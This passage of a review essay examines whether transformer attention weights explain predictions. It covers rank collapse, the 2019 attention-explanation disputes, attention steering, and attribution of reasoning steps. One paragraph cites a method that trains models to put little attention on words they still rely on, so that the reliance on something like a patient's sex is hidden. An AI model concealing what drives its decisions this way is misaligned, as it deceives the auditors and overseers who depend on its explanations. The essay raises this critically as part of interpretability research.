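Berman and Stapleton's criterion for independence is that attention scores between different tokens should be much smaller in magnitude than the score from a token to itself. But adding a constant to all of a token's scores can change whether the criterion is met without changing the token's attention weights. Their measurements avoid this problem by using normalised weights, but weights between nearby tokens can also fall because attention has moved to a sink or to more distant tokens.

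Their conclusion could still be right, since merging removes boundaries inside the most predictable pairs. Counting how often each pair of tokens occurs at a given distance would test it without a transformer. The count would need a correction for small samples, because every merge enlarges the vocabulary, which increases the upward bias.

### Dependence that attention did not create

Even if attention weights correlated with dependence, attention might not cause the dependence. Repeated words and pairs such as "New" and "York" already have dependent vectors before the first layer.

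Topic has the same effect over longer distances. Suppose half the texts in a collection are about hockey and half are about baseball. At each of two positions, the word belongs to the text's own sport 90% of the time and to the other sport 10% of the time, and within texts about the same sport the two positions are independent. Across the whole collection, the two words belong to the same sport in 82% of texts, and knowing the sport of one gives 0.32 bits of information about the sport of the other. Among hockey texts alone, it gives no information.

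When researchers pool token pairs from different parts of a text, the vectors of neighbouring tokens look dependent because both carry signs of a similar position, whether early or late.

Word identity and position also affect the attention weights. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) describes one head in a model's first layer that attends mostly to the nearest tokens, and another that gives very high scores to identical tokens, so each token attends mainly to itself. Repeated and neighbouring words could therefore have both large weights and dependent representations without either causing the other. A convincing comparison would test whether pairs with larger weights are still more dependent when the words, their distance and the topic are held fixed.

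### When all representations become alike

Attention also creates similarity that depends little on individual links. Abnar and Zuidema (2020) point out in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* that information from different tokens becomes increasingly mixed from layer to layer. Two tokens in a late layer may therefore share content from many tokens in earlier layers, regardless of the attention weight between them.

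In the extreme case, every token ends up with the same vector. This is called rank collapse, because a matrix with identical rows has rank one. Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021) prove in *Attention is not all you need* that it happens extremely fast in a network of only attention layers, without residual connections or feed-forward blocks.

Averaging with fixed weights already makes token vectors more alike. If each of two tokens takes 0.6 of its own vector and 0.4 of the other's, the difference between them shrinks to a fifth of its size in each layer. Attention makes the vectors converge faster because its weights depend on the representations. Each token's vector is the sum of a part common to all tokens and a remainder. The common part of the queries affects every receiving token's weights in the same way, so the weights differ between tokens only through products of a query remainder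 and a key remainder. As the remainders shrink, all tokens attend in nearly the same way, and their outputs become nearly the same average.

If r is the size of the remainder, a layer with one head turns it into at most c r³, where c depends on the size of the learned matrices. After L layers, the limit is

c^((3^L − 1)/2) × r^(3^L)

With c = 1 and r = 0.5, the upper bound is 0.125 after one layer, 0.002 after two and less than 0.00000001 after three. The theorem guarantees collapse only when the matrices and the initial remainder are small enough, but Dong and colleagues also saw collapse in experiments well outside that range.

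Residual connections are the main thing that counters the collapse, since they let a token's vector bypass any or all of the attention layers. The proof for this is weaker, showing that infinitely many parameter settings, such as those where every value matrix is zero, prevent the remainder from shrinking. It leaves a tight bound for realistic settings as an open problem. Feed-forward blocks slow the collapse because they can enlarge small differences between tokens. Dong and colleagues concluded that normalisation plays no role, but *Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking* (2026) cites later work in which its effect varies with the conditions, and a preprint arguing that residual connections prevent collapse only when the weights are large.

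Collapse occurs in practice. *Why Post-Norm Transformers Collapse* (2026) reports it in 48-layer models that normalise after each block, as the original 2017 transformer did. Models that normalise before each block are less prone to it, but *Force without transmission* (2026) induced it in small models of this type by changing the strength of the residual connections. *On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer* (2025) describes a partial form in GPT-2 Medium and image transformers, where many but not all token representations point in exactly the same direction.

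Collapse makes pairwise measures useless for judging attention. If all tokens in a text share one vector, every pair has a cosine of 1, including pairs with almost no attention between them. The mutual information between tokens is as high as possible if the shared vector differs from text to text, and zero if it is always the same. The usual measure of collapse doesn't distinguish these cases. *KiteNorm* (2026), for example, uses an average "token correlation" that doesn't subtract the mean, so a constant direction common to all tokens raises it.

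### Pairs of tokens and whole passages

A complete table of the dependence between every two tokens would still leave out dependence that involves several tokens at once, as in the XOR example, where neither word alone revealed the judge's decision. Chen and colleagues show that this matters in ordinary text. They compare two quantities:

- two-point mutual information, between two single tokens a given distance apart
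- bipartite mutual information, between the whole first half and the whole second half of a passage

Two-point information, between single tokens, can be computed directly from counts. Counting doesn't work for bipartite information, between the two halves of a passage, because almost no passage occurs twice. Chen and colleagues instead used a language model, LLaMA 3.1 405B, to estimate how much more probable the second half becomes when the model has seen the first. On Wikipedia and a collection of old books, two-point information fell as a power law with the distance between tokens, while bipartite information grew as a power law with the length of the passage, over thousands of tokens.

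Joint mutual information can't be calculated from the mutual information between pairs of tokens. Chen and colleagues constructed two families of random sequences with the same decline in two-point information, but bipartite information grew as a power of the length in one family, as it does in language, and only as the logarithm of the length in the other. Adding up pairs can also overcount. In the text that repeats a single word, chosen from eight, each of 100 earlier tokens shares 3 bits with the next token. These add up to 300 bits, but the 100 tokens together provide only 3 bits about the next one.

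A transformer can use joint dependence, as the XOR example showed, but its attention map has no entry for a group of tokens that are informative only together. Two tokens that matter only in combination can each receive a moderate weight, and the map then looks the same as if each mattered separately. *Enhancing Attention with Higher-Order Attention* (Cukier, 2026) proposes forms of attention, based on conditional mutual information, that would relate a key token to pairs of query tokens.

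## Does changing the attention weights change the prediction?

If a prediction depends on which tokens a model attends to, then changing the attention weights should change the prediction. Two groups tested this in 2019 and got discouraging results, which started a long dispute. Most of the models in that dispute were not transformers, so we should be careful when applying the results to transformers.

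### Two experiments from 2019

Jain and Wallace (*Attention is not Explanation*, 2019) argued that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of each word's importance, and very different weights should change the prediction. They tested this on text classification, question answering, and judging whether one sentence follows from another. Their main model combined a recurrent encoder (a BiLSTM) with a single attention step, as in the mutual-information experiments described earlier.

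They first compared the attention weights with gradients and with leave-one-out scores, using Kendall's τ. This is the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. On IMDB film reviews, τ between weights and gradients averaged 0.37, so the two rankings agreed on about 68% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. On newsgroup posts about hockey and baseball, τ was only 0.08 for one class and 0.13 for the other. The average τ between weights and leave-one-out scores ranged from 0.05 to 0.44 across all tasks. On all but one dataset, leave-one-out scores agreed more closely with gradients than with attention weights.

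Agreement was much higher when the encoder processed each word separately. The average τ with gradients was between 0.65 and 0.81 on the classification tasks. Some of this agreement results from how Jain and Wallace computed gradients. They held the attention weights fixed, so in such a simple model the gradient for a word is its attention weight times a factor that depends on the word's own state. But τ with leave-one-out, which lets the weights change, was also about 0.375 higher on average than with the BiLSTM. Jain and Wallace suspect that the BiLSTM lowers agreement by letting every word influence the hidden states at other positions.

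For the second test, they kept the hidden states and shuffled the weights among them, 100 times per text. Many predictions hardly changed, even when the original weights had been concentrated on a few words. They then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the original ones while changing the prediction by at most 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). They measured the difference by Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical weights and 0.69 for two sets with no attended word in common. For many texts, the search found weights with a divergence close to 0.69. In one negative film review, the model attended strongly to "waste". The search found weights that shifted the attention to "was", and the predicted probability of a positive review was 0.01 with either set of weights.

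Changing the weights can leave the prediction nearly unchanged because the classifier computes its score from a weighted average of hidden states, which is equivalent to scoring each state and averaging the scores. If three states have scores of 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1, every possible set of weights gives a probability between 0.87 and 0.89. When the prediction is confident, the score can change even more. For example, if the original probability is 0.01, any score below about −3.9 keeps the prediction within the tolerance. Weights mattered more when a few words determined the answer, as in hospital notes that recorded a diagnosis of diabetes.

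Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested the weaker claim that attention weights correctly rank the hidden states entering the attention step by importance, regardless of which words those states represent. They used masking to remove states in models that sort texts into five or ten classes. Removing the most attended state usually changed the output more than removing a random one. But the difference was often close to zero, even when the two weights were 0.4 apart, and in most texts the predicted class stayed the same.

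They then removed states one after another until the predicted class changed. A good ranking should require few removals. Ranking states by attention often did better than a random order, but it did worse than ranking them by the gradient of the decision with respect to each attention weight. In 10 of the 16 models with a recurrent or convolutional encoder, the gradient order needed fewer removals than the attention order for over half of the texts. In all 16, the gradient order beat attention on at least 1.6 times as many texts as attention beat it.

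The comparison slightly favours gradients because Serrano and Smith computed them for the class that the model had chosen. A gradient therefore distinguishes a state that supports this class from one that opposes it, which an attention weight can't do because it is never negative. A strongly attended state may oppose the chosen class, in which case removing it strengthens the prediction. Serrano and Smith acknowledge that attention might do better under a looser definition of importance that counts influence towards any class.

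The type of encoder again made a large difference. With a recurrent encoder, removing a large part of the text's hidden states often left the predicted class unchanged. The class changed after far fewer removals with a convolutional encoder, which mixes only neighbouring words, and after fewer still with no encoder. With no encoder, attention ranked the states about as well as gradients did, or better. Serrano and Smith concluded that attention "noisily predicts" importance, a more moderate conclusion than the other paper's title.

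### Weights that a model could have learned

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the weak correlations but not the argument from alternative weights. Training adjusts the attention component together with the rest of the model, they pointed out, whereas Jain and Wallace detached it and made up new weights for each text separately. That doesn't show that any trained model would produce such weights. They also objected that a second explanation doesn't make the first one false. An average IMDB review has 179 tokens, and a two-class classifier boils them down to one number, so many weightings will give the same prediction. (The identifiability proof discussed earlier rests on a similar count.)

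They first checked whether the tasks needed attention by training models with the same weight on every word. F1 (a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1) fell only from 0.964 to 0.960 on the news topics, and from 0.942 to 0.934 on the hockey and baseball posts. They set both datasets aside, since we learn little from shuffling weights that a model doesn't need. On the diabetes notes, F1 fell further, from 0.775 to 0.706.

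They also trained eight models that differed only in their random starting values. On SST, the single-sentence film reviews, the models attended to much the same words. For patients without diabetes, the weights varied widely from model to model, so the large divergences found by the earlier search were less surprising.

Their main test was an adversary that had to learn its weights. They trained a second model to imitate the first one's predictions while attending differently, by minimising

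(distance between predictions) − λ × (distance between attention weights)

where a larger λ puts more emphasis on the difference in attention. The adversary has one set of parameters for all texts, so it can't invent weights case by case. It succeeded anyway. On IMDB with λ = 0.001, the average divergence from the original weights was 0.615, close to the maximum of 0.69, and F1 was 0.905 compared with 0.902 for the original model. For a given change in predictions, though, the learned weights differed less from the original than the ones made up for each text, so Jain and Wallace had exaggerated how freely the weights can vary.

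The last test used the weights in a simpler network that processes each word on its own. If the weights mark useful words, they should help this network too. The table gives F1 scores for the full models and for the simple network under three sets of weights, with the adversary at λ = 0.001.

| Dataset | Original model | Adversary | Simple network, original weights | Simple network, equal weights | Simple network, adversary's weights |
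|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.690 | 0.753 | 0.404 | 0.503 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.938 | 0.931 | 0.873 | 0.932 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.815 | 0.824 | 0.812 | 0.592 |
| IMDB | 0.902 | 0.905 | 0.905 | 0.863 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped the simple network on every dataset, so they are not arbitrary. Wiegreffe and Pinter take the adversary's poor results as evidence that its weights are not an equally good explanation.

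But the IMDB row also supports the opposing view. The adversary classified reviews as well as the original model did, even though its weights hurt the performance of a network that processes each word separately. The adversary's BiLSTM had presumably moved the relevant information to other positions, where the attention step picked it up. The weights were part of the adversary's computation, but the most heavily weighted words were not the ones that mattered. So the simple network tests whether weights point to informative words, not whether they are faithful to the model that produced them.

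Wiegreffe and Pinter largely agree that the answer depends on what one wants from an explanation. A plausible explanation only has to make sense to a reader, and several can be plausible at once. They warn researchers who want the one faithful account of a model's decision to be cautious because of the adversaries.

### The case for saliency methods

Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, asked why researchers were defending attention as a way to explain predictions. Most papers in the dispute were about which input words mattered most to a prediction, and their implied reader was a developer who needs a faithful answer. Input saliency methods, including gradients, integrated gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation and leave-one-out, address that question directly. Most of them follow the computation from the input words to the output, whereas an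 attention weight describes only one step. Researchers were also using gradients to check attention, which suggests that they already trusted gradients more.

Convenience is a weak reason to prefer attention weights to gradients, because computing a gradient takes one line of code and one backward pass. Bastings and Filippova also cite a method by Pruthi and colleagues (2020) that trains models to put little weight on chosen words while still relying on them. Someone could use this method to hide a model's reliance on a patient's sex, for example, because the attention map would show little weight on the words that reveal it.

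They argue that attention has no advantage over saliency methods for this particular goal, but they don't claim that saliency methods are reliable. Deleting a word can produce a text unlike anything in the training data, so the prediction may change because the input is odd and not because the word mattered. Some saliency methods also give unintuitive results, and a list of scores for single words can't show how words interact. They still consider what attention heads do a good research topic, and *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes how the dispute led researchers towards removing heads and observing the effects.

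### What carries over to transformers

In most of these experiments, a recurrent encoder had already carried information between words, and attention only pooled the results. Bastings and Filippova report that Mohankumar and colleagues (2020) found the hidden states of such encoders to be very similar to one another. Averaging similar vectors gives much the same result whatever the weights.

In a transformer, attention carries the information between tokens, so changing the weights could do more harm than in a recurrent model. We therefore can't infer from the classification results that a transformer would work equally well with uniform or shuffled weights. Even among recurrent models, the finding depended on the task. Bastings and Filippova report that Vashishth and colleagues (2019) found that random weights barely affected text classification, but uniform weights badly damaged translation.

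The experiments also froze the hidden states, which is easy when attention comes last. In a transformer, changing the attention weights in layer 5 changes the representations in layer 6, which changes the queries, keys and attention weights in every later layer. Editing one head may have little effect because other heads carry the same information, but editing all heads in all layers can affect the model in ways that no single attention map shows.

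Two problems explained in earlier sections still apply here. The vector at a word's position may hold information from other words, and quite different weights can give a head the same output.

### Raising attention to function words

Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, studied the idea that articles, prepositions and punctuation help a language model retain earlier context. If attention to these function words provides that help, increasing it should help the model retain more. To test this, they added a constant of up to 2.0 to the attention score of every function word, in all heads and layers of four models.

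To confirm that attention had moved, Dangal and Shakya measured the average weight on function words five tokens back. It rose by 16% in OPT-1.3B (from 0.0113 to 0.0131) and by 24% in LLaMA-3.2-1B (from 0.0112 to 0.0139). They found no significant benefit from the change in GPT-2 or LLaMA-3.2-1B. LLaMA-3.2-3B got worse, by up to 5.03 percentage points. OPT-1.3B improved by an average of 1.6 points at distances of 10 to 30 tokens but got worse by 0.3 points at 40 to 90. They conclude that average attention is "largely descriptive rather than prescriptive".

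The evidence for this is thin. The average weight rose by only about 0.002 to 0.003 per token in absolute terms. Many such shifts could add up, but Dangal and Shakya don't report the total, and they checked the shift only at a distance of five tokens. They acknowledge that an attention sink may have absorbed the change at the longer distances.

The shift is also suspiciously small. Adding 2 to a score multiplies its exponential by 7.4, so in a head that gives function words 20% of its attention, their share should rise to 65%. For their share to rise by only 16% to 24%, they would already need about four fifths of the attention, unless the edits in early layers lowered the scores in later ones. In OPT-1.3B, the value before the edit also matches, to four decimals, the average for all tokens at that distance in another experiment. Perhaps the check averaged over all tokens by mistake, in which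 case the shift to function words was larger than reported.

Each LLaMA result rests on two random seeds. With two seeds, a t-test on the seed averages needs a difference almost 13 times its standard error to reach the usual significance threshold, so the lack of a significant benefit in the 1B model is weak evidence that there is no benefit. Dangal and Shakya call the harm in the 3B model preliminary for the same reason. The GPT-2 result is more reliable because it uses ten seeds.

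Dangal and Shakya don't make clear what got better or worse. They describe the outcome as contextual retrieval but report it in percentage points of "degradation", and their only formula for degradation measures how attention falls with distance. If they used that formula here, this experiment didn't measure predictions.

Even if editing the attention weights did not improve predictions, that would not mean the edit had no effect. It takes attention away from content words, which could easily cancel any gain. If the harm in the 3B model is real, it would show that the weights do matter.

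Their other argument is that models whose attention falls faster with distance aren't worse at retrieval. They hid a made-up name among three similar ones and checked whether the model ranked the right one highest. At 80 tokens, OPT-1.3B succeeded in 84.0% of trials and LLaMA-3.2-1B in 58.5%. But attention had fallen by 82% in OPT and by 90% in LLaMA, so the model that kept more of its attention did better. They describe this as the opposite of what the fall in attention would predict, when it is exactly what it would predict. (Two models can't establish a trend either way. Within each of the two, retrieval improved with distance while attention fell, which does count against a simple link, although the spacing between the facts changed as well.)

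### When steering attention works

Other researchers have changed models' behavior with almost the same edit, which raises the attention on a chosen part of the prompt, usually an instruction.

SpotLight, the method in Venkateswaran and Contractor's *Spotlight Your Instructions* (2025), raises attention to the instruction only when it is low. In every head and layer, it adds up the attention weights that a token gives to the instruction. If this total, ψ, is below a target, SpotLight adds log(target/ψ) to the attention score of every instruction token. With a target of 0.1, a total of 0.01 becomes about 0.092.

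Increasing attention to the instructions improved the IFEval results of all seven instruction-tuned models tested, which had 3 to 72 billion parameters. IFEval checks simple requirements such as a minimum number of words. The share of prompts for which a model followed every instruction rose by 5 to 11 percentage points, and for Llama 3.1 8B it rose from 42% to 51%. In one example, Qwen2.5 7B ignored an instruction not to discuss investments and wrote about Bitcoin, but it complied with more attention on the instructions.

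The rate of exact answers on HotpotQA also rose by 2 to 6 points in all seven models when Venkateswaran and Contractor raised attention to the supporting facts. Because they used the dataset's own labels to locate those facts, the gain shows that attention affects the answer, but not that the method would help someone who doesn't know where the facts are. Raising attention didn't make responses more helpful or supportive when the instructions called for that, and an extreme target made the output incoherent.

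In *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models*, Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues (2025) add a constant B to the attention scores of instruction tokens in all heads and layers. Dangal and Shakya applied the same operation to function words. If an instruction has 5% of a head's attention, B = 2 raises it to 28% and lowers the share of all other tokens from 95% to 72%. Guardieiro and colleagues report that on 15 tasks, mainly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the method matched or beat plain prompting and the other steering methods they tried.

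They explain the effect as a competition between the instruction and the rest of the prompt. The constant B multiplies the instruction's influence by e^B, so conflicting text needs more influence to override it. Consistent with this, in a small model trained on artificial logic problems, a misleading suffix needed more repetitions to cause two kinds of error when B was larger. The theory also predicts that too large a B will make the instruction outweigh the details of the user's question. On problems without a misleading suffix, B = 2.5 lowered the small model's accuracy only from 99.6% to 99.3%, but that model is far simpler than a language model.

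The difference between these cases and the null results probably depends partly on which tokens gain attention. Raising a token's score moves the head's output towards that token's value vector, which helps only if the vector carries something the task needs. IFEval checks whether a model follows instructions such as writing more than 400 words, so the tokens in those instructions are likely to carry useful information. A comma may have little to add, and the many function words in a text can pull the output in different directions. The steering studies also used instruction-tuned models, which had learned to act on instructions, while Dangal and Shakya used base models. Model size alone doesn't explain the difference, since SpotLight worked in a model with 3 billion parameters.

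The measures differ too. SpotLight was judged on hundreds of prompts by whether the response met the instruction. A cleaner comparison would apply the same constant to instructions and to function words, using the same model and test, but none of these papers does this.

These results don't show that a large attention weight indicates a large effect. In *Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026), the experimenters inserted one of five texts into a model's context. The text that received the most attention had no effect on the model's behaviour, and the only one that had an effect received less. The study was small, with attention measured in a single layer on 36 matched cases. Its findings are compatible with the earlier results, because more attention to an instruction can make a model more likely to follow it even if we can't tell from the attention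 on two different texts which has the greater influence. *Concept-Grounded Attention* (2026), which adds information from a graph to the attention computation, accordingly pairs each measurement of attention with a separate test of the output.

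## Do attention weights show which text a language model used in its reasoning?

Reasoning models often write thousands of tokens of intermediate steps before they answer. To find out how a model reached its answer, we can look at the attention weights from the answer, or from a late step, back to earlier text, and assume that the model relied most on the text with the largest weights. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026), for example, uses this idea to identify influential sentences in a model's reasoning by how much attention selected heads give them from several steps later.

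### Billions of weights, and relays through written text

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) studied DeepSeek R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a reasoning model with 48 layers of 40 attention heads each. Its responses to hard maths problems averaged about 4,200 tokens and 144 sentences. For one response of that length, the model computes about 17 billion attention weights.

To make attention weights readable, researchers average them over heads and over the tokens in each sentence, which can hide an important weight. Suppose one token gives a weight of 0.9 to a number in an earlier sentence, and both sentences have 30 tokens. That weight is one of 900 for the pair of sentences, so it adds only 0.001 to the pair's average. If only one head does this, averaging over all 1,920 heads in a model reduces that contribution to about 0.0000005. For comparison, attention spread evenly over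 4,000 tokens would give every pair of sentences an average of 0.00025.

Information can also reach the answer indirectly. One token's vector can carry information from another, and a reasoning model can reuse information from text it has already written. Suppose a prompt mentions three boxes of four pens, and the model writes "3 × 4 = 12" and later "12 − 2 = 10". The last step can take the 12 from the model's own text without attending to the sentence about the boxes, although the answer depends on that sentence.

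### Heads that attend to what they copy

Copying is a good first case to study because the experimenter knows which earlier text the model must copy. An induction head is an attention head that helps a model repeat a sequence from earlier in the text. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes heads that copy the next token from heads that copy a whole word made of several tokens.

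Feucht and colleagues measured what each head does by transplanting its output. One prompt contained a sequence of random tokens twice, so the model could copy from the first half. In a second prompt, the first half was different, so there was nothing to copy. They took one head's output from the first prompt, put it into the second, and recorded how much the probability of the correct token rose. To find heads that copy whole words, they transplanted the output at the position just before a word began and checked whether the word's second token became more likely after its first.

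They then compared these causal scores with attention. In Llama-2-7B, a head's score for copying tokens correlated at 0.63 with its attention to the token it should copy, and its score for copying words correlated at 0.44 with its attention to the word's last token. Both correlations were statistically significant in all four models tested. The Llama-2-7B correlations correspond to about 40% and 19% of the variance, so attention is a useful but rough guide to which heads do the copying.

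Before making this comparison, Feucht and colleagues multiplied each raw attention weight by the length of the value vector and rescaled the results to sum to one, partly to discount the start marker. The correlations compare heads on prompts built for copying, so they don't show whether attention can identify which of two sentences the model used for a particular prediction.

The heads that copy words also show why the attended position can be misleading. When Llama-2-7B was about to copy "windowpane", these heads attended to the final token, "ane", because the vector there tends to hold information about the whole word. Someone who read the attention map literally would wrongly conclude that the model had used only those three letters.

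### Comparing attention with resampled reasoning

Bogdan and colleagues studied ten maths problems that the model solves 25% to 75% of the time, using one correct and one incorrect response to each. They looked for heads that concentrate on a few earlier sentences, rather than averaging all heads. For every head, they computed a score for each sentence, equal to how much attention it received from sentences at least four places later. They selected the heads whose scores had the highest kurtosis, a statistic that is large when a few values lie far above the rest, and called them receiver heads.

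To measure a sentence's effect, the researchers had the model continue its reasoning 100 times with the sentence in place and 100 times from just before it, so that the model wrote a replacement. They kept only the cases in which the replacement had a different meaning, and checked how the final answers and later sentences changed. Sentences that received more attention from receiver heads tended to have more effect on later sentences, but the rank correlation averaged only 0.22 (95% confidence interval 0.17 to 0.30).

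A correlation of 0.22 is low, but it isn't obvious how high it should be. Bogdan and colleagues also ran a masking test, in which they blocked all attention to one sentence, in every head and layer, and measured how the predictions for the tokens of each later sentence changed. The results of this test had a rank correlation of just 0.20 with those from resampling, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five places apart. So two direct interventions on the same reasoning barely agreed with each other. (The figures aren't strictly comparable, since 0.22 describes totals for single sentences and 0.20 describes pairs.)

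Part of the disagreement comes from how the interventions treat later text. In one problem, the model must find how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. It first guesses 20, then converts the number to decimal, gets 419,430, and works out that the answer is 19. If we removed the sentence that states 419,430 and let the model continue, it would probably redo the conversion and reach the same answer. Resampling would then give the sentence little importance, even though later steps use the number. Masking keeps the later text fixed, so it can detect this dependence.

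Masking is therefore the more relevant comparison for finding which text a step drew on. Bogdan and colleagues make this comparison in a case study of the hexadecimal problem. Many of the sentences that stood out under masking also received a lot of attention from receiver heads. This is encouraging, but it comes from one response to one problem. They also acknowledge that masking all attention to a sentence puts the model in a condition that did not occur in its training.

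Sentences in which the model checks its work were among the most attended, but they had relatively little effect on the final answer when measured by resampling. They tend to come in the second half of a response, and Bogdan and colleagues say that a sentence's position distorts the attention measure. Position could therefore account for some of the agreement or disagreement between attention and resampling.

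Selecting heads by kurtosis may also matter less than it seems. The 16 heads with the highest kurtosis attended to similar sentences, with an average correlation of 0.60, but the correlation was already 0.45 for randomly chosen heads. Removing 512 of the 1,920 heads lowered accuracy from 64% to 28% when the removed heads were those with the highest kurtosis, and to 37% when they were mostly other heads from the same layers. Removing 128 heads made no significant difference in either case. Receiver heads thus seem somewhat more important than others, but this doesn't by itself show that the sentences they attend to are more important too.

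### Learning which heads to trust

Kurtosis is a guess about which heads are informative. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, instead learn it from removal experiments. Their method, AT2, gives each head h a coefficient θ_h and scores a piece of earlier text s by

score(s) = Σ_h θ_h A_h(s)

where A_h(s) is head h's total attention to the tokens of s, averaged over the tokens of the response. To find the coefficients, they delete random subsets of the earlier text from many training examples and record how the probability of the original response changes. They choose the coefficients that best predict these changes. For a new text, AT2 needs no deletions, only the attention weights that the model has already computed.

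One of their examples shows why the choice of head matters. Phi-3.5-mini was given a report of an American football game and asked for Neil Rackers' shortest field goal. It answered 21 yards and added that he had made three, of 27, 21 and 25 yards. While the model wrote the second sentence, a head in layer 19 attended strongly to those three numbers in the report. Two other heads attended to parts of the report that seem unrelated. Averaging the three heads' attention weights would make the useful head's pattern harder to see.

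Cohen-Wang and colleagues test their scores on new deletions. One test deletes the highest-scoring pieces of text and measures how far the log-probability of the response falls. Another deletes random subsets and computes the rank correlation between the response's actual probabilities and the summed scores of the remaining text. They apply the method and the tests to two tasks: tracing a response to a supplied document, and tracing a final answer to the reasoning the model wrote before it. They report that AT2 performs about as well as methods that run many deletions for every new text, even where a plain average over heads is quite inaccurate.

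This is the best evidence here that attention weights contain usable information about which text a model relied on, but it supports a weaker claim than the one we started with. The coefficients can be negative, so more attention from some heads can lower a sentence's score. A coefficient can correct for a head whose output hardly matters, but not for one token having a much shorter value vector than another in the same head. The method also has to learn its coefficients from removal experiments on the model it will explain, so it can't fully replace them.

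Deletion can also miss text the model used, because reasoning text often repeats itself. If a model states 419,430 twice, deleting only one of the sentences may change nothing. AT2's training partly deals with this because some random subsets leave out both copies.

### Following influence through the written steps

The pen example had a different problem: the last step may depend on a prompt sentence that it never attends to. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, address it with a method called CAGE. They start from any method that scores how much each earlier sentence influenced each generated sentence. They set negative scores to zero and rescale the rest so that the scores for each generated sentence sum to one. If A is the resulting matrix, the total influence along all routes is

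A + A² + A³ + … = A(I − A)⁻¹

This resembles attention rollout, but with sentences as the steps instead of layers. In the pen example, suppose the last step draws 0.7 of its influence from "3 × 4 = 12" and 0.3 from a prompt sentence about two lost pens, while "3 × 4 = 12" draws all of its influence from the sentence about the boxes. The sentence about the boxes then has a direct score of zero but a CAGE score of 0.7 × 1 = 0.7.

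Walker and Ewetz tested the scores by replacing prompt sentences with end-of-sequence tokens, highest-scoring first, and tracking how quickly the probability of the output fell. They used Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on maths problems, questions about long texts, and a fact-repetition task. Adding the indirect routes improved the result in all 120 comparisons, by an average of 11% to 16% depending on the set of tests. This is good evidence that the direct links from an answer to the prompt don't show everything the answer depends on.

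It is much weaker evidence about attention. Three of the five baseline methods remove or replace text. The other two are integrated gradients and integrated gradients multiplied by attention, so attention was never tested alone. We can still check whether multiplying by attention helped. The table gives one of the two measures, for the direct scores on the larger model of each family. Lower values are better.

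| Task and model | Integrated gradients | The same × attention | Best text-removal method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long texts, Llama 3 8B | 0.474 | 0.470 | 0.332 |
| Long texts, Qwen 3 8B | 0.395 | 0.383 | 0.249 |
| Facts, Llama 3 8B | 0.299 | 0.303 | 0.217 |
| Facts, Qwen 3 8B | 0.210 | 0.235 | 0.185 |
| Maths, Llama 3 8B | 0.429 | 0.429 | 0.238 |
| Maths, Qwen 3 8B | 0.204 | 0.223 | 0.161 |

If we include the smaller models, adding attention to the gradients improved the score in five of 12 cases, worsened it in six and left it unchanged in one, so it gave no consistent benefit. We should somewhat discount the large advantage of the best text-removal method, because it replaces sentences with end-of-sequence tokens, exactly as the test does.

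A separate test added irrelevant sentences to the maths problems and checked whether each relevant sentence's share of the influence was within 50% of an equal share. Multiplying the direct scores by attention worsened the result in all four models, most clearly in Qwen 3 8B (from 0.58 to 0.41). But there is no reason why a model should rely equally on every relevant sentence.

These tests also deleted only sentences of the prompt. They don't show whether CAGE, or attention, correctly ranks the reasoning steps themselves.

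### Changing the flow between steps

Xu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Fails Where Step Flow Breaks*, look at the links between steps and then try to repair them. Their measure, Step-Saliency, multiplies each attention weight by the gradient of the loss with respect to that weight and takes the absolute value. Since a head's output is Σ_j a_ij v_j, this gradient is g_i · v_j, where g_i is the gradient of the loss at the output. Their measure for one head is therefore

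|a_ij (g_i · v_j)|

which is the size of token j's contribution in the direction that affects the loss. A sink with a large weight and a tiny value vector scores low. So Step-Saliency is closer to contribution than to attention, and its results aren't evidence for reading raw weights. The absolute value also hides whether a token made the prediction more or less likely.

Xu and colleagues averaged these scores over heads and steps and compared correct with incorrect responses to the same questions. In the incorrect responses, early layers focused more on the current step and its neighbours and less on the question. In late layers, the final summary had weaker links to the reasoning before it.

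They then used a method called StepFlow to change the model's computation as it wrote. In the first quarter of the layers, StepFlow raises attention to the question while the model reasons, and to the reasoning while it writes the summary, whenever that attention falls below a threshold of at most 15%. In the last quarter, it adds a small multiple of the previous step's average value vector to the first token of each new step. With both changes, R1-Distill-32B's accuracy on AIME25, a set of 30 competition problems, rose from 54.9% to 66.7%.

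For gpt-oss-20b, accuracy on the same problems rose from 62.0% to 64.5% with the attention change alone, and to 69.2% with both parts of StepFlow. This suggests that more attention to the question can improve the answer, in line with the steering experiments in the previous section. But the other part of StepFlow adds value vectors in late layers and doesn't edit attention weights, so the full gain can't be attributed to attention.

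The harder question is whether the weak links caused the errors. Xu and colleagues call the causal connection "suggestive rather than formally proved". One of their checks does support it. On a set of graduate-level science questions, they replaced the boundaries between reasoning steps with random positions:

| Accuracy (%) | R1-Distill-32B | gpt-oss-20b | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No StepFlow | 62.1 | 65.2 | 58.1 |
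| Random boundaries | 62.5 | 66.8 | 59.5 |
| Real boundaries | 64.5 | 70.3 | 63.3 |

With random boundaries, less than a third of the gain remained. StepFlow therefore doesn't work just by disturbing the model. (Xu and colleagues describe this as a loss of at most 2.0 points under extreme changes, but their own figures show losses of up to 3.8.)

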